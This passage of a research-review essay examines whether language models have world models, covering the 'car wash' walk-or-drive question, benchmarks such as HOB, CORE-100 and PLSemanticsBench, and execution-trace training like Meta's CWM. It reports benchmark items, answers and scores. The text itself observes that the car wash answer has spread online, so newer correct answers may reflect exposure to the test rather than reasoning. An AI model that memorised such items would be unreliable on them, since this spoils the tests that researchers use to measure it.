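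LeCun and others would argue for training world models directly instead of predicting tokens. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested three such systems, including LeWM, which is from a family of designs that LeCun proposed. They chose simple tasks: swinging up a pendulum, balancing a pole on a cart and reaching a target with a jointed arm. They gave each system a series of actions and compared the internal states it predicted with the ones it calculated from what actually happened.

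When working from camera images, two of the systems could score well on a task even though their predictions went wrong within a few steps, because other parts, trained directly on rewards, made up for the poor predictions. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed those parts from one system and planned with its predictions alone, its performance on the pendulum and the cart fell sharply. Versions that received exact positions and velocities instead of images predicted well, and their performance did not drop in this way. LeWM has no reward-trained parts, and its predictions were not accurate enough for it to do well without them.

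A system that predicts tokens or states can therefore succeed at a task despite having a poor model of the dynamics. Sequence prediction can produce a model of the world. Othello-GPT learned to represent the board without being given one, and its moves change when someone edits that representation. But the model that prediction produces may not suit other purposes. What a network learns depends on which facts its training objective rewards, how its inputs represent the world and how much of the past they include, and a high score on familiar sequences is little evidence of what it has learned. In the informative tests, the experimenters changed something, by turning over a disc, asking for a force or sending a taxi down the wrong street.

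## The car wash question and unstated physical constraints

The Othello and orbit networks trained only on moves and positions. Large language models train on text that includes plenty about cars, and any chatbot can explain what happens at a car wash. In February 2026 a Mastodon user named Kévin told chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) reports that he tried Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral, and all four wrongly told him to walk.

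The advice to walk would suit almost any other errand of that length. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* quotes one model's reasoning that starting the car and finding a parking space would take longer than walking. But the car has to be at the car wash, which the question doesn't state, so walking there achieves nothing. Jo connects the failure to the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. The problem is that a reasoning program has no general method for telling which unstated facts matter.

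In the car wash question, precedent and consequence favour different answers, and no experimenter had to create the conflict. In text about going somewhere 50 metres away, people nearly always walk, but the car has to be at the car wash to be washed.

### Fifty-three models and ten thousand people

In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich put the question to 53 models through Opper, which sells access to many models through one service. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. On a single run, 42 chose "walk". Opper then ran the question ten more times on each model. Five chose "drive" every time (Claude Opus 4.6, Grok-4 and three of Google's Gemini models), 15 chose it sometimes and 33 never did.

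Some responses correctly recommended driving, but not because the car has to be at the car wash. On the first run, Perplexity's Sonar recommended driving on the grounds that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 metres. It repeated this argument in all ten later runs but recommended walking each time.

The polling company Rapidata gave 10,000 people the same question with the same two options, and 71.5 per cent chose to drive. Seven of the 53 models did better. Opper has a commercial interest in the result, since the article recommends its own tools for giving models more context. But it published the data from every run, and researchers without such an interest have found the same failure.

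### How the answer changes with distance

A tally of right answers can't show what the answers depend on. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, a different group from the one that trained Othello-GPT, measured this directly in seven open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. For each question they compared the probabilities that a model gave to the two possible answers:

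s = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

A positive score favours walking and a negative one favours driving. Each extra unit multiplies the odds on walking by about 2.7.

Li and colleagues varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, once for a car wash and once for a coffee shop. For coffee, walking makes sense when the shop is near and driving when it is far. For the car wash, driving is right at every distance. If the constraint settled the matter, the car wash score would stay negative throughout and the distance would make no difference. If the constraint were only one influence among others, the car wash curve would have the shape of the coffee curve, moved down by some amount δ:

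s(car wash, distance) ≈ s(coffee, distance) + δ

All seven models showed the second pattern. These are the scores for four of them:

| Model | Coffee shop at 10 m | Car wash at 10 m | Average shift | Car wash score first favours driving at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | −10.1 | 1 km |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | −2.9 | 2 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | −2.0 | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | −2.5 | 10 m |

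The constraint had a large effect on Qwen3-32B. At 10 metres, changing the coffee shop to a car wash cut the odds in favour of walking from about 4,400 to 1 to about 130 to 1, though walking was still by far the more likely answer.

GPT-OSS-120B was the only model of the seven that preferred driving in all six wordings of the car wash question. But its average shift was smaller than Qwen3-32B's, and its car wash score still fell as the distance grew, so a test of accuracy would wrongly single it out as the one that took the car into account. It answered correctly because it barely favoured walking to begin with. Even for coffee 10 metres away, its odds on walking were only about 2.5 to 1, so a modest shift was enough to change the answer. Such a slight preference is easily reversed, and in Opper's test, which worded the question differently and required a reason, the same model said drive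 once in ten runs.

Li and colleagues support their reading with the correlation between the two curves, which was at least 0.80 for every model. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because any two curves that fall steadily with distance will correlate. The gap between the curves was also not always constant. For Qwen3-8B, it was 8.8 at 10 metres but averaged 4.9 overall. The firmer result is that the preference for driving to a car wash depended on the distance at all.

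The method also takes the model's answer before the model has written any reasoning, and reasoning first may change the result. *The Car Wash Problem*, a post on the Hugging Face forum, analysed the written reasoning of Qwen3-14B and reported that the model answered correctly 75 per cent of the time without a special prompt. In the distance study, the same model favoured walking in all six wordings.

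A constraint that only shifts a model's score can still be strong enough to determine its choice. Li and colleagues ran a similar test with a cheap shop that could not provide the service needed, and varied the shop's price. Five of the six models chose the other shop at every price, although their scores changed with the price.

### Constraints that are not there

To see how common the failure is, Li and colleagues wrote the Heuristic Override Benchmark, or HOB, a set of 500 everyday questions. In 142 of them an obvious cue, such as a short distance or a low price, points to an action that an unstated constraint rules out. The constraints are of five kinds:

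- presence, where a thing has to be at the destination, like the car
- capability, where the means can't do the job, like carrying a sofa on foot
- validity, where some precondition fails, like driving on a flat tyre
- scope, where the place doesn't offer the service
- procedure, where a step is missing or the shop is shut

Fourteen models averaged 84.2 per cent on these 142 questions, so they handled most of the hidden constraints correctly. Presence constraints were by far the hardest, at 61.5 per cent, while averages for the other kinds ranged from 81.7 to 93.3. On 19 questions that each came in three versions, accuracy rose from 70.0 to 84.3 per cent as the cue weakened, for example when the car wash was two miles away instead of 50 metres.

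But a model could do well on such questions by always choosing the cautious action. Driving is the right answer if the person wants the car washed, but not if they want to buy a gift card at the counter. HOB includes questions rewritten in this way, and average accuracy on them was only 73.9 per cent. The comparison with the original questions is loose because the rewrites often changed much more than the constraint.

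Li and colleagues therefore built CORE-100, a set of 100 paired questions that differ by a word or two. In one pair, a couch that is too heavy to carry becomes a lamp. Five people judged each version, and a question survived only if at least four of them preferred the same action. Ten models then answered every question seven times. Their paired score is

S = p_A − p_R

where p_A is how often a model chooses the cautious action, such as driving, when the constraint applies, and p_R is how often it does so after the edit has removed the constraint. A model that always drives has a p_A of 1 and a p_R of 1, so its S is 0. A model that drives exactly when it needs to has an S of 1.

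| | p_A | p_R | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |

(The values of S come from unrounded figures.)

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint that applied, and on the trick questions alone it came first of the ten. It also chose the cautious action in 18 per cent of the cases that did not call for it, which put it fourth on the paired score. All ten models applied absent constraints more often than they missed real ones, so accuracy on the trick questions flatters every one of them. The fair comparison is with average accuracy over both versions, which equals (1 + S)/2. The trick questions overstate this by

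½ × [p_R − (1 − p_A)]

GPT-5.4 scores 0.92 on the trick questions and about 0.81 over the pairs. The difference, about 0.11, is half of 0.31 − 0.08.

The paired score treats the two errors as equally bad, but in practice they often aren't. Someone who drives to collect a lamp can still bring it home, but someone who walks to collect a couch can't. In the edited versions, the "right" answer is the one people prefer, and the other action would usually work too. A high p_R is therefore good evidence that a model's answer does not follow the deciding fact closely, but weaker evidence that its advice would fail.

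DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about the same as the human raters. Its 95 per cent interval runs from 0.82 to 0.92, and the intervals of DeepSeek R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 also include the human score. The comparison favours the humans because Li and colleagues used the same ratings to remove questions on which people disagreed, so a new group of people would probably score lower.

Presence was again the weakest category. On the 16 presence questions in CORE-100, the ten models together respected the constraint 73 per cent of the time, against 92 per cent or more for every other kind of constraint. Asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted, they said drive 46 per cent of the time. Results on presence questions varied widely between models, from 47 per cent for GPT-5.4 to 100 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. LeCun's explanation for the limits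 of text may apply here, though Li and colleagues do not test it. People write about opening hours and about whether a sofa will fit, but hardly anyone needs to write that a car must be at the car wash.

Some language models make a related error in technical calculations. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) describes calculations in which the experimenters changed one condition so that the standard method no longer applied. They worked out beforehand which wrong numbers that method would give, and several models returned exactly those numbers. This is about as direct a sign as a test can produce that those models were relying on precedent.

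### Having the constraint and using it

A model that answers "walk" might lack the relevant fact, or might have it and not use it. Most of the evidence favours the second explanation. Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car wash question 20 times, with the distance raised to 100 metres, and it answered "walk" every time. When Jo then asked how the car would get washed if its owner was walking, the model corrected itself in 19 of the 20 conversations. The follow-up question reveals the mistake, but it adds no information about cars.

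CORE-100 contains a better-controlled version of this test. Li and colleagues added a clause stating the constraint, for instance that the couch was far too heavy to carry, and compared its effect with that of an irrelevant clause of the same length about the colour of the couch's cover. Stating the constraint raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy by 16 percentage points more than the irrelevant clause did, and GPT-OSS-120B's by 12 points more. When the text stated the constraint, all ten models respected it at least 95 per cent of the time.

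In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, three of the same researchers, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), studied two open-weight models. They trained probes, like those in the Othello work, to tell from a model's internal signals whether the constraint applied. The probes were right 94.5 per cent of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88 per cent for GPT-OSS-20B. The researchers then took the signals each model produced when the prompt stated the constraint and copied them into its processing of a prompt that did not. In Qwen3-14B this moved the score 6.4 units towards the right answer. In GPT-OSS-20B it moved the score by less than a tenth of a unit, so the information the probe had found there had no visible influence on the answer. Editing Othello-GPT's board, by contrast, reliably changed its moves. The probe figures need some caution because the researchers seem to have used an earlier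 and looser set of pairs, and a probe may have picked up other differences in the wording.

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, found a similar gap in newer models. They wrote 1,145 requests for plans that cannot work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or filling a battery-electric car at a petrol station, and included numbers that invite calculation. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the 12 models, spotted the problem and declined to go ahead in 54.8 per cent of cases, and GPT-5.5 did so in 45.5 per cent. Other models spotted the problem but went ahead anyway, as GLM-5.1 did in 86 per cent of the cases where it had recognised the flaw. When Wu and colleagues asked about the underlying fact on its own, the models that had gone along with a plan usually answered correctly.

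These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues kept rewriting the requests until a strong model failed on them. The set also contains no plans that would work, so a model that objected to every plan would score well.

### Prompts that fix the answer

If a model has a fact but doesn't use it, the right prompt might help. Jo compared two prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.5. One supplied facts about the user, including that she was at home and that her Honda Civic was in the driveway. The other supplied no facts but told the model to set out the situation, task, action and result in that order, a scheme that job candidates use for interview answers. The model answered "drive" in 6 of 20 trials with the facts, while the scheme raised the count from 0 to 17 of 20.

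Whether the model answered correctly seems to have depended on the line about the task. In all 17 correct answers, that line was about getting the car to the car wash, and in the three wrong ones it was about the person. This makes sense because the model predicts each token from the earlier ones, so once it has written that the car must get to the car wash, the next words depend on that constraint.

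The gain did not hold in a longer prompt. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Jo added the same scheme to the prompt of InterviewMate, a program that coaches people through job interviews. The prompt had more than 60 lines and included instructions such as "Lead with specifics". With the scheme alone, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a newer model, said to drive in all 100 trials. With the long prompt, it said to drive in none of 20 trials with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another. One response opened with "Short answer: Walk.", then worked through the scheme and correctly concluded that the car had to be at the car wash.

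Jo blames the instructions that put the conclusion before the reasoning. That fits this response, but the long prompt also told the model to play a candidate in an interview, so the order of the answer may not be the only cause. Sonnet 4.6 was also not tested without a prompt, so it is unclear how much the scheme was still contributing.

A larger problem is that every trial asked about washing the car, so a prompt that made a model say "drive" to everything would have scored just as well. Li and colleagues tested three general prompts on both halves of the CORE-100 pairs. The prompts told the model to think step by step, to list the conditions for reaching the goal, or to break the goal into steps. Across four models, only one of the 12 comparisons showed a gain that held up after correction for the number of tests. Breaking the goal into steps raised DeepSeek R1's paired score by 0.04.

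On HOB, listing the conditions raised the share of questions that GPT-5.4 got right on all ten attempts from 65.8 to 74.8 per cent. Llama 4 Scout's overall score also rose, but its score on the questions with a hidden constraint, which the prompt was meant to help with, fell from 66.9 to 57.0 per cent. On CORE-100, the same prompt lowered GPT-5.4's paired score by 0.04 because the model applied more constraints that weren't there.

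Jo's result and this one may both be right. Sonnet 4.5 began at zero on a single question, so it had plenty of room to improve, while most of the models in the paired test were already close to perfect when the constraint applied. But nobody has shown that a model using Jo's scheme could still recommend walking to buy the gift card.

Language models used as graders have the same weakness. Li and colleagues told GPT-5.4 which constraint a pair was about and asked it to mark the answers. In the versions where the constraint did not apply, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong. It made no mistakes when given only the question, the correct answer and the response.

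### Whether the question is fair

Some people objected that the question breaks the rules of conversation. A person usually asks whether to walk or drive only if both would work, so a cooperative listener looks for a situation in which the question makes sense, such as one where the car is already at the car wash. In Wunderlich's test, Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking there and then driving the car through the wash, which is good advice if the car is already there.

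This probably explains some of the answers, but it can't explain all of them. Jo told Sonnet 4.5 that the car was in the driveway, and the model still failed to recommend driving in 14 of 20 trials. The reasons models usually gave, such as fuel and the short distance, don't depend on where the car is. The human raters for CORE-100 also largely agreed on the answers to questions of the same form.

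The other objection is that people get it wrong too. More than a quarter of Rapidata's 10,000 respondents said to walk. Some of them may have clicked without reading, but Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, found errors in people that are harder to attribute to carelessness. They gave 142 people and 46 language models short scenarios with a missing word and two options for filling it. In one, soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the options are that the soup gets "warmer" or "colder".

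People chose correctly 71 per cent of the time, and irrelevant details affected their answers. In a scenario about coffee on the table, 79 per cent said that it would get colder, but fewer than 1 per cent said the same about stew. People were also more accurate when asked whether Chicago is still north of someone who turns around than when asked the same about a painting. Many of the same scenarios were also hard for the models. Across question types, the scores of Gemma 4 12B, an open-weight model from Google, correlated with human accuracy at 0.89.

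In a second group, people who got a question wrong tended to get it wrong again when it was repeated later, so they were not just guessing. Some of the errors may come from the same conversational habit as the car wash answers. A storyteller who mentions a stove implies that it matters, so readers may assume that Ali is about to heat the stew. But this doesn't explain why people were twice as likely to think a table would get wet when someone knocked over an empty teapot as when someone knocked over an empty jar.

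Studdiford and Lupyan also looked inside the models for the source of the pattern. They sorted attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from one token to another, into two groups. One group responded mainly to content that should not affect the answer, such as a painting or a mountain, and the other mainly to the relation that decides it, such as north or south. Switching off the first group reduced the match between Gemma's answers and people's far more than switching off the second did. The models therefore represented the abstract relation, but their human-like answers relied more on the particular content.

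This supports the critics' account of the mechanism, because these models do respond to the familiar associations of the words. But it weakens the contrast that Sutton and others draw between models and people. If an error on a stew question showed that a system has no model of the world, then almost everyone in the study would lack one. However, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 scored 90 and 87 per cent, well above the human average, and their answers resembled people's less because they avoided mistakes that people make. Studdiford and Lupyan could not examine the internal workings of the strongest models, so what those models do differently is unknown.

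### Newer models

The original question has lost much of its value as a test. The question and its answer have spread widely online since February 2026, so precedent now also favors driving. In one of Opper's *I want to wash my car* polls, Perplexity's Sonar Pro chose driving, and its answer named the "car wash test" and noted that most AI models fail it. Opper also shows Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash choosing to drive for the right reason. Those answers could come from reasoning about what the errand requires or from earlier exposure to the question. The publicity has not reached every model, since 36 of 49 votes in another undated Opper poll were still for walking.

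Paired questions are a more reliable test, because a model that has merely learned "drive" from the publicity will also give that answer for the person buying a gift card. The CORE-100 results describe models as of July 2026. No one appears to have published results on either the original question or the pairs for any model released since September 2026.

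## Running programs when the rules are changed

The car wash question depends on an unstated rule, and people disagree about the answer. The result of a computer program is less open to dispute, because each line has an exact consequence. An experimenter can also change the rules of the programming language without changing the program. A model that relies on what usually follows such code will then give the old answer, which is now wrong.

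Programmers sometimes make such changes themselves. Python lets them redefine the plus sign for a new type of object. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the redefined sign subtracts, so "adding" 10 and 3 prints 7.

### A small language and its rules

Thimmaiah and colleagues built a benchmark, PLSemanticsBench, around this idea. Its programs are in C⋆, a small language that looks like C and has whole-number variables, arithmetic, comparisons, if-statements and loops. Along with each program, the model usually receives formal rules for what every part of the language does. The rule for addition amounts to this:

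if v₃ = v₁ + v₂, then the expression "v₁ + v₂" evaluates to v₃

The plus sign inside the quotation marks is a symbol in the program, and the one outside is the arithmetic operation. In the swapped version of the language, the operation becomes subtraction but the symbol stays the same. This version also swaps multiplication with division, "less than" with "greater than", "equal" with "not equal", and "and" with "or".

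Here is a three-line program, leaving out the lines that declare the variables:

```
x = (12 + 4);
y = (x / 2);
z = (y - 3);
```

| Line | Normal rules | Swapped rules |
|---|---|---|
| `x = (12 + 4)` | x = 12 + 4 = 16 | x = 12 − 4 = 8 |
| `y = (x / 2)` | y = 16 ÷ 2 = 8 | y = 8 × 2 = 16 |
| `z = (y - 3)` | z = 8 − 3 = 5 | z = 16 + 3 = 19 |

Following precedent gives 5 for z, while following the supplied rules gives 19. A model that applied the new rule everywhere except the second line would get 7.

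Loops make such slips more serious. Suppose n starts at 1 and a loop adds 1 to it while `n < 5`. Normally n ends at 5. Under the swapped rules the condition means "n is greater than 5", so the loop never starts and n stays at 1. A model that applied the new meaning of `+` but not of `<` would keep subtracting 1 for ever.

Another version of the language replaces the familiar operators and keywords with letters from Caucasian Albanian, an ancient script that rarely appears in training text. The operations don't change, so the letter that replaces the plus sign still means addition. The model has to work out from the rules what each letter does.

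The benchmark has three tasks:

- predict the final value of every variable
- name, in order, the rules needed to execute a single statement
- write a full execution trace, giving every rule the program uses and the values of the variables after each one

Thimmaiah and colleagues wrote the rules in two standard notations. One, small-step semantics, has 78 rules and divides each calculation into very small steps. The other, the K framework, has 36 broader rules. They first checked that the models could read both notations by asking multiple-choice questions that matched rules to English descriptions. Most models scored close to 100 per cent, even on the changed rules, so later mistakes are unlikely to come from misreading the notation.

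### Swapped symbols and unfamiliar symbols

Thimmaiah and colleagues tested 11 models, all from 2024 and 2025. The easiest set of programs consists of 162 adapted from human solutions to coding problems, with a median length of 19 lines. These are the percentages of programs for which some of the models predicted every final value correctly, with the rules in the K notation:

| Model | No rules given | Normal rules | Swapped symbols | Unfamiliar symbols |
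|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, told to reason first | 75 | 75 | 3 | 56 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 84 | 93 | 21 | 72 |
| QwQ 32B | 93 | 98 | 71 | 82 |
| o3-mini | 94 | 100 | 41 | 84 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 99 | 79 | 94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93 | 100 | 97 | 94 |

In their summary, Thimmaiah and colleagues report accuracy of up to 90 per cent under normal rules and drops of as much as 40 to 60 points when the rules change or the programs get harder. The range is wider on these short programs, where several models scored 98 per cent or more under normal rules, and the DeepSeek model fell from 95 per cent to 3 per cent with the small-step notation when the symbols were swapped.

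Comparing the last two columns separates the effect of habit from the general difficulty of new rules. Llama got 56 per cent right with unfamiliar letters but only 3 per cent with swapped symbols, so it could evidently use new rules but mostly failed when a symbol already had another meaning. General difficulty would not explain this gap, because the unfamiliar letters should have been at least as hard as the swap, since they make the model look up even the assignment sign and the word "while". The swap was harder than the unfamiliar letters for every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro.

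The comparison is imperfect because a program with unfamiliar letters keeps its familiar structure. A letter between a variable and a 0 at the start of a program probably means assignment, and a letter in a loop step that changes a counter by 1 is probably a plus sign. Guessing from precedent this way would give the right answer here but the wrong one in the swapped version, so the scores for unfamiliar letters may overstate how closely the models followed the rules. Thimmaiah and colleagues ruled out another explanation, that rare letters are hard because each takes up several tokens. GPT-4o-mini did no better with single-token symbols.

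Asking models to reason before answering helped them run programs but did not help them apply the new meanings. For the four models not trained to reason at length, it raised accuracy under normal rules from 26–29 per cent to 70–78 per cent. Under swapped rules, the same four scored 4–6 per cent without reasoning and 2–8 per cent with it.

The notation used for the rules also affected accuracy. QwQ got 71 per cent of the swapped programs right with the K rules but only 7 per cent with the small-step rules, although both describe the same language.

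Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 and 98 per cent on the swapped programs in the two notations. So at least one 2025 model could use the meaning its given rules assigned to a plus sign, even though that meaning contradicted nearly everything in its training text, as long as the program was short.

### Longer programs and full traces

Two other sets of programs are harder. The first contains programming contest solutions that a language model translated into C⋆, with a median length of 106 lines. A fuzzer, a tool that generates random but valid code, produced the second, which has deeply nested loops and a median length of 794 lines. Gemini 2.5 Pro still got 85 to 87 per cent of the translated programs right with swapped symbols. On the fuzzer's programs, it scored 69 per cent under normal rules, 47 to 49 per cent with unfamiliar symbols, and 26 to 39 per cent with swapped symbols.

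The number of steps can't explain the whole difference between these sets, because the median run is about as long in both, at 180 and 190 steps. The fuzzer's programs are far larger and have more variables to track, and they serve no purpose, so a model can't guess the result from a program's apparent purpose. One wrong variable also makes the whole answer wrong. Gemini got about 95 per cent of individual variables right on these programs under normal rules, and between 53 and 71 per cent under swapped ones.

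Full traces were much harder, even for the short programs. Only four models got any completely right, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 35 per cent. A trace must list every rule in the right order, and the sample program in the prompt takes ten steps just to declare two variables and stop on entering its first loop. If errors were independent, a model that got each step right 95 per cent of the time would get a whole 20-step trace right only 36 per cent of the time.

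Gemini scored 35 per cent under the changed rules and 32 per cent under the normal ones, so its failures on this task have little to do with habit. They seem to come from the difficulty of keeping a long, exact record, which is a different weakness from the one the swapped symbols expose.

### Newer results

In *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, members of the same group (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) later gave open-source coding models a simpler task that doesn't require writing a long trace. The models had to predict whether a C⋆ program would run or stop with an error, and which rule any error broke. The errors include dividing by zero and using a variable before declaring it. Under the swapped rules, `5 / 0` is a multiplication and runs normally, while `5 * 0` is a division by zero and causes an error. The models still relied on the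 familiar meanings and did especially badly when the rules changed.

Agents with tools can do much better in programming languages they don't know. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) compares several agents on problems in four languages. GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning setting, solved 80, 80, 80 and 79 problems. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 80, 70, 64 and 64, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 65 in one language and no more than six in any other. Metaprogramming means writing programs that produce other programs. An agent can write a script in a familiar language that generates the unfamiliar code, so these scores don't show how well the model could follow that code unaided.

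*Code over Words* (2026) takes a similarly indirect approach to games whose rules change. A language model asked directly for the next move tends to act on what objects usually do. Instead, the model writes the current rules as a short Python program that predicts the next state, and an ordinary search program uses it to plan. The training examples come in pairs that show the same scene under contradictory rules, so the model can't learn to write the right code from the scene alone.

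No one appears to have published PLSemanticsBench scores for the leading models of 2026. Given how well Gemini 2.5 Pro did in 2025, short programs with swapped symbols are probably no longer hard for the best of them, though the larger programs may still be hard.

### Training on what programs do

The opposite approach is to keep the rules fixed and show the model a very large number of programs running. Code on the internet rarely comes with a record of what each line did. In September 2025 Meta released the Code World Model, a language model with 32 billion weights whose training included such records. *CWM* (Meta FAIR CodeGen Team, 2025) describes how it was made.

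The team first trained the model on 8 trillion tokens of general text and code. For the next 5 trillion, 30 per cent of the data consisted mainly of Python execution traces and records of agents working in software environments. The team had traced more than 120 million Python functions, along with solutions to contest problems and the tests of real software projects. Each trace alternates between the values of the local variables and the line that runs next. For a Python version of the three-line program, with `//` for whole-number division, it would look roughly like this:

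| Variables that have changed | Line that runs next |
|---|---|
| none | `x = 12 + 4` |
| x = 16 | `y = x // 2` |
| y = 8 | `z = y - 3` |
| z = 5 | `return z` |

This is the formula for a world model written as text, with the variables as the state, the line of code as the action, and the next row as the new state. The model still trains by predicting the next token, but the text is a log of what happened, so Sutton's distinction between predicting what people will say and predicting what will happen doesn't apply to this part of the training.

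On CruxEval, a model has to predict what each of 800 short Python functions returns for a given input. CWM got 94 per cent right when it reasoned in ordinary language and 88 per cent when it wrote a full trace. The traces averaged 497 tokens, against 1,164 for the ordinary-language reasoning. When CWM had to skip straight to the return value in its trace format, it scored 58 per cent, so some of its success depended on working through the steps.

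The team trained smaller models with 8 billion weights on different mixtures of data to see what each kind contributed. SWE-bench Verified, in the last column, tests whether a model can fix real bugs in software projects.

| Training data | CruxEval output (%) | SWE-bench Verified (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base mixture and GitHub pull requests | 44.6 | 18.6 |
| The same, plus execution traces | 73.9 | 18.4 |
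| The same, plus agent records | 74.5 | 22.1 |

The first column is relevant to Bender and Koller's claim that a network trained only on Java code could not execute a program. A model trained without the traces predicted nearly half the outputs, so its training text must have contained some information about what code does. That text also included ordinary writing about programs, so this was not the code-only case Bender and Koller described. But training on the traces added 29 points, which supports their view that code alone is a poor source of this knowledge.

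The traces did not improve the repair of real software, at least in models of this size. The pull requests had already raised the repair score from 14.6 to 18.6 per cent, and adding the records of agents running commands and reading the results raised it further. Traces also gave no visible advantage in predicting whether a program would ever stop. CWM and Qwen3-32B, a general model of the same size, both scored 94 per cent on that test when they reasoned at length.

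In a follow-up from the same laboratory, *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python*, Beck, Gehring and colleagues (2026) trained models to skip ahead in a program by predicting its state after commands such as "step over this function" or "run to this line". Their 32-billion-weight model predicted the next state correctly more than 90 per cent of the time for the main commands. It can also work backwards from a result to suggest inputs that would have produced it, though many inputs may fit.

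### Where simulated runs go wrong

Rahmani (2026), in *Debugging Code World Models*, looked for the causes of CWM's errors. Some traces ran out of tokens before the program finished. Most of the other errors involved strings, which are pieces of text stored in a variable. Strings made up 46 per cent of the correct outputs on CruxEval but 73 per cent of the wrong predictions.

Rahmani tested whether strings were the cause by nesting simple functions inside one another and changing only the type of data. At five levels of nesting, CWM got the right answer on all 70 programs that used other types, such as numbers, lists and sets. On programs that used strings, it was right 75 per cent of the time at two levels and 25 per cent at five.

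The individual string functions were not the main problem, because Rahmani kept only those that CWM usually got right on their own, with an average accuracy of 95.3 per cent. If the errors were independent, accuracy at five levels would be about

0.953⁵ ≈ 0.79

and not 0.25. Rahmani blames the way models divide text into tokens. The separator "-." is one token when it stands alone, but in the string "a-.-.b" the same characters fall into different tokens. A model told to split the string at that separator can't find the token it is looking for. The nested functions also produce strings that look less and less like anything people write, which might have the same effect, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

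Rahmani also tested programs of up to 128 lines, in which each line rearranges the values of five variables and the model has to say where the values end up. CWM's accuracy collapsed beyond 64 lines, usually because it lost its place and wrote down the wrong next line, even though the program was in the prompt. When Rahmani supplied the correct line at each step and left CWM to work out only the new values, it was still 90 per cent accurate after 128 lines.

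Larger programs remain hard for general models working without tools. In *CodeAlchemy*, Gupta, Prasad and Panda (2026) describe 1.3 million new traces in 14 languages and a test produced by the same process. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reproduced 5.6 per cent of the test's traces exactly. This result is a poor guide to performance on typical code, because Gupta and colleagues chose the programs on which two smaller models had done worst, after excluding those on which both had failed almost completely.

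### Right answers from wrong steps

A correct final answer doesn't prove that a model followed the program. In *StepCodeReasoner*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) added print statements to Python functions to record the true values at several points, then compared models' predictions with those values. CodeReasoner, an earlier 7-billion-weight model trained by rewarding correct final answers, got 85.6 per cent of CruxEval outputs right but only 63.5 per cent of the intermediate values.

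Wang and colleagues therefore rewarded the intermediate values as well. Their method compares several attempts at the same program and favours those that did better at each checkpoint. It also gives extra credit to correct steps that lead to further correct steps:

credit for step i = rᵢ × (1 + average of r over the later steps)

Here r is 1 for a correct value and 0 for a wrong one. With four checkpoints, a correct first step earns 2 if the other three are also correct and 1 if they are all wrong. A wrong first step earns nothing, even if the model gets later values right.

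| Model (7 billion weights) | Intermediate values correct (%) | Final answers correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CodeReasoner | 63.5 | 85.6 |
| Trained on traces, then rewarded for final answers only | 66.3 | 84.5 |
| StepCodeReasoner | 80.7 | 91.6 |

The second row is the more useful comparison because that model had already learned the format of the traces. CodeReasoner may have lost some points simply because it had not learned that format. Elsewhere the paper gives 88.0 for the second-row model's final answers, which would make the gain smaller.

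Wang and colleagues' results give only limited support to their claim that their model, StepCodeReasoner, has internalised the execution of code. When they removed the print statements and asked directly for the answer, it averaged 84.8 per cent over CruxEval's two tasks, predicting outputs and inputs, while CodeReasoner scored 86.0. StepCodeReasoner did better than CodeReasoner only when it wrote out the intermediate values. As with CWM's traces, the benefit for other programming work was small. StepCodeReasoner averaged 64.8 per cent on three code-writing tests, compared with 63.4 for the model it started from.

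### Learned rules or a very large body of precedent

Memory of whole programs can't explain CWM's success on long runs, even though its training data contained a huge number of running programs. There are 120 ways to rearrange five variables, so a program with 128 rearrangements could take more than 10²⁶⁰ forms. Almost none of these can have been in the training data, so the model must be combining shorter pieces.

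CWM may well handle individual lines of code by precedent, since its training data contains a great many lines like `x = x + 1`. But an ordinary interpreter, the software that runs Python, also applies a fixed response to each kind of instruction. The important difference is how widely each response applies. CWM's responses to numbers and lists seem to be general, while its responses to strings fail on unusual ones. These responses are closer to a set of rules with gaps than to a record of past cases.

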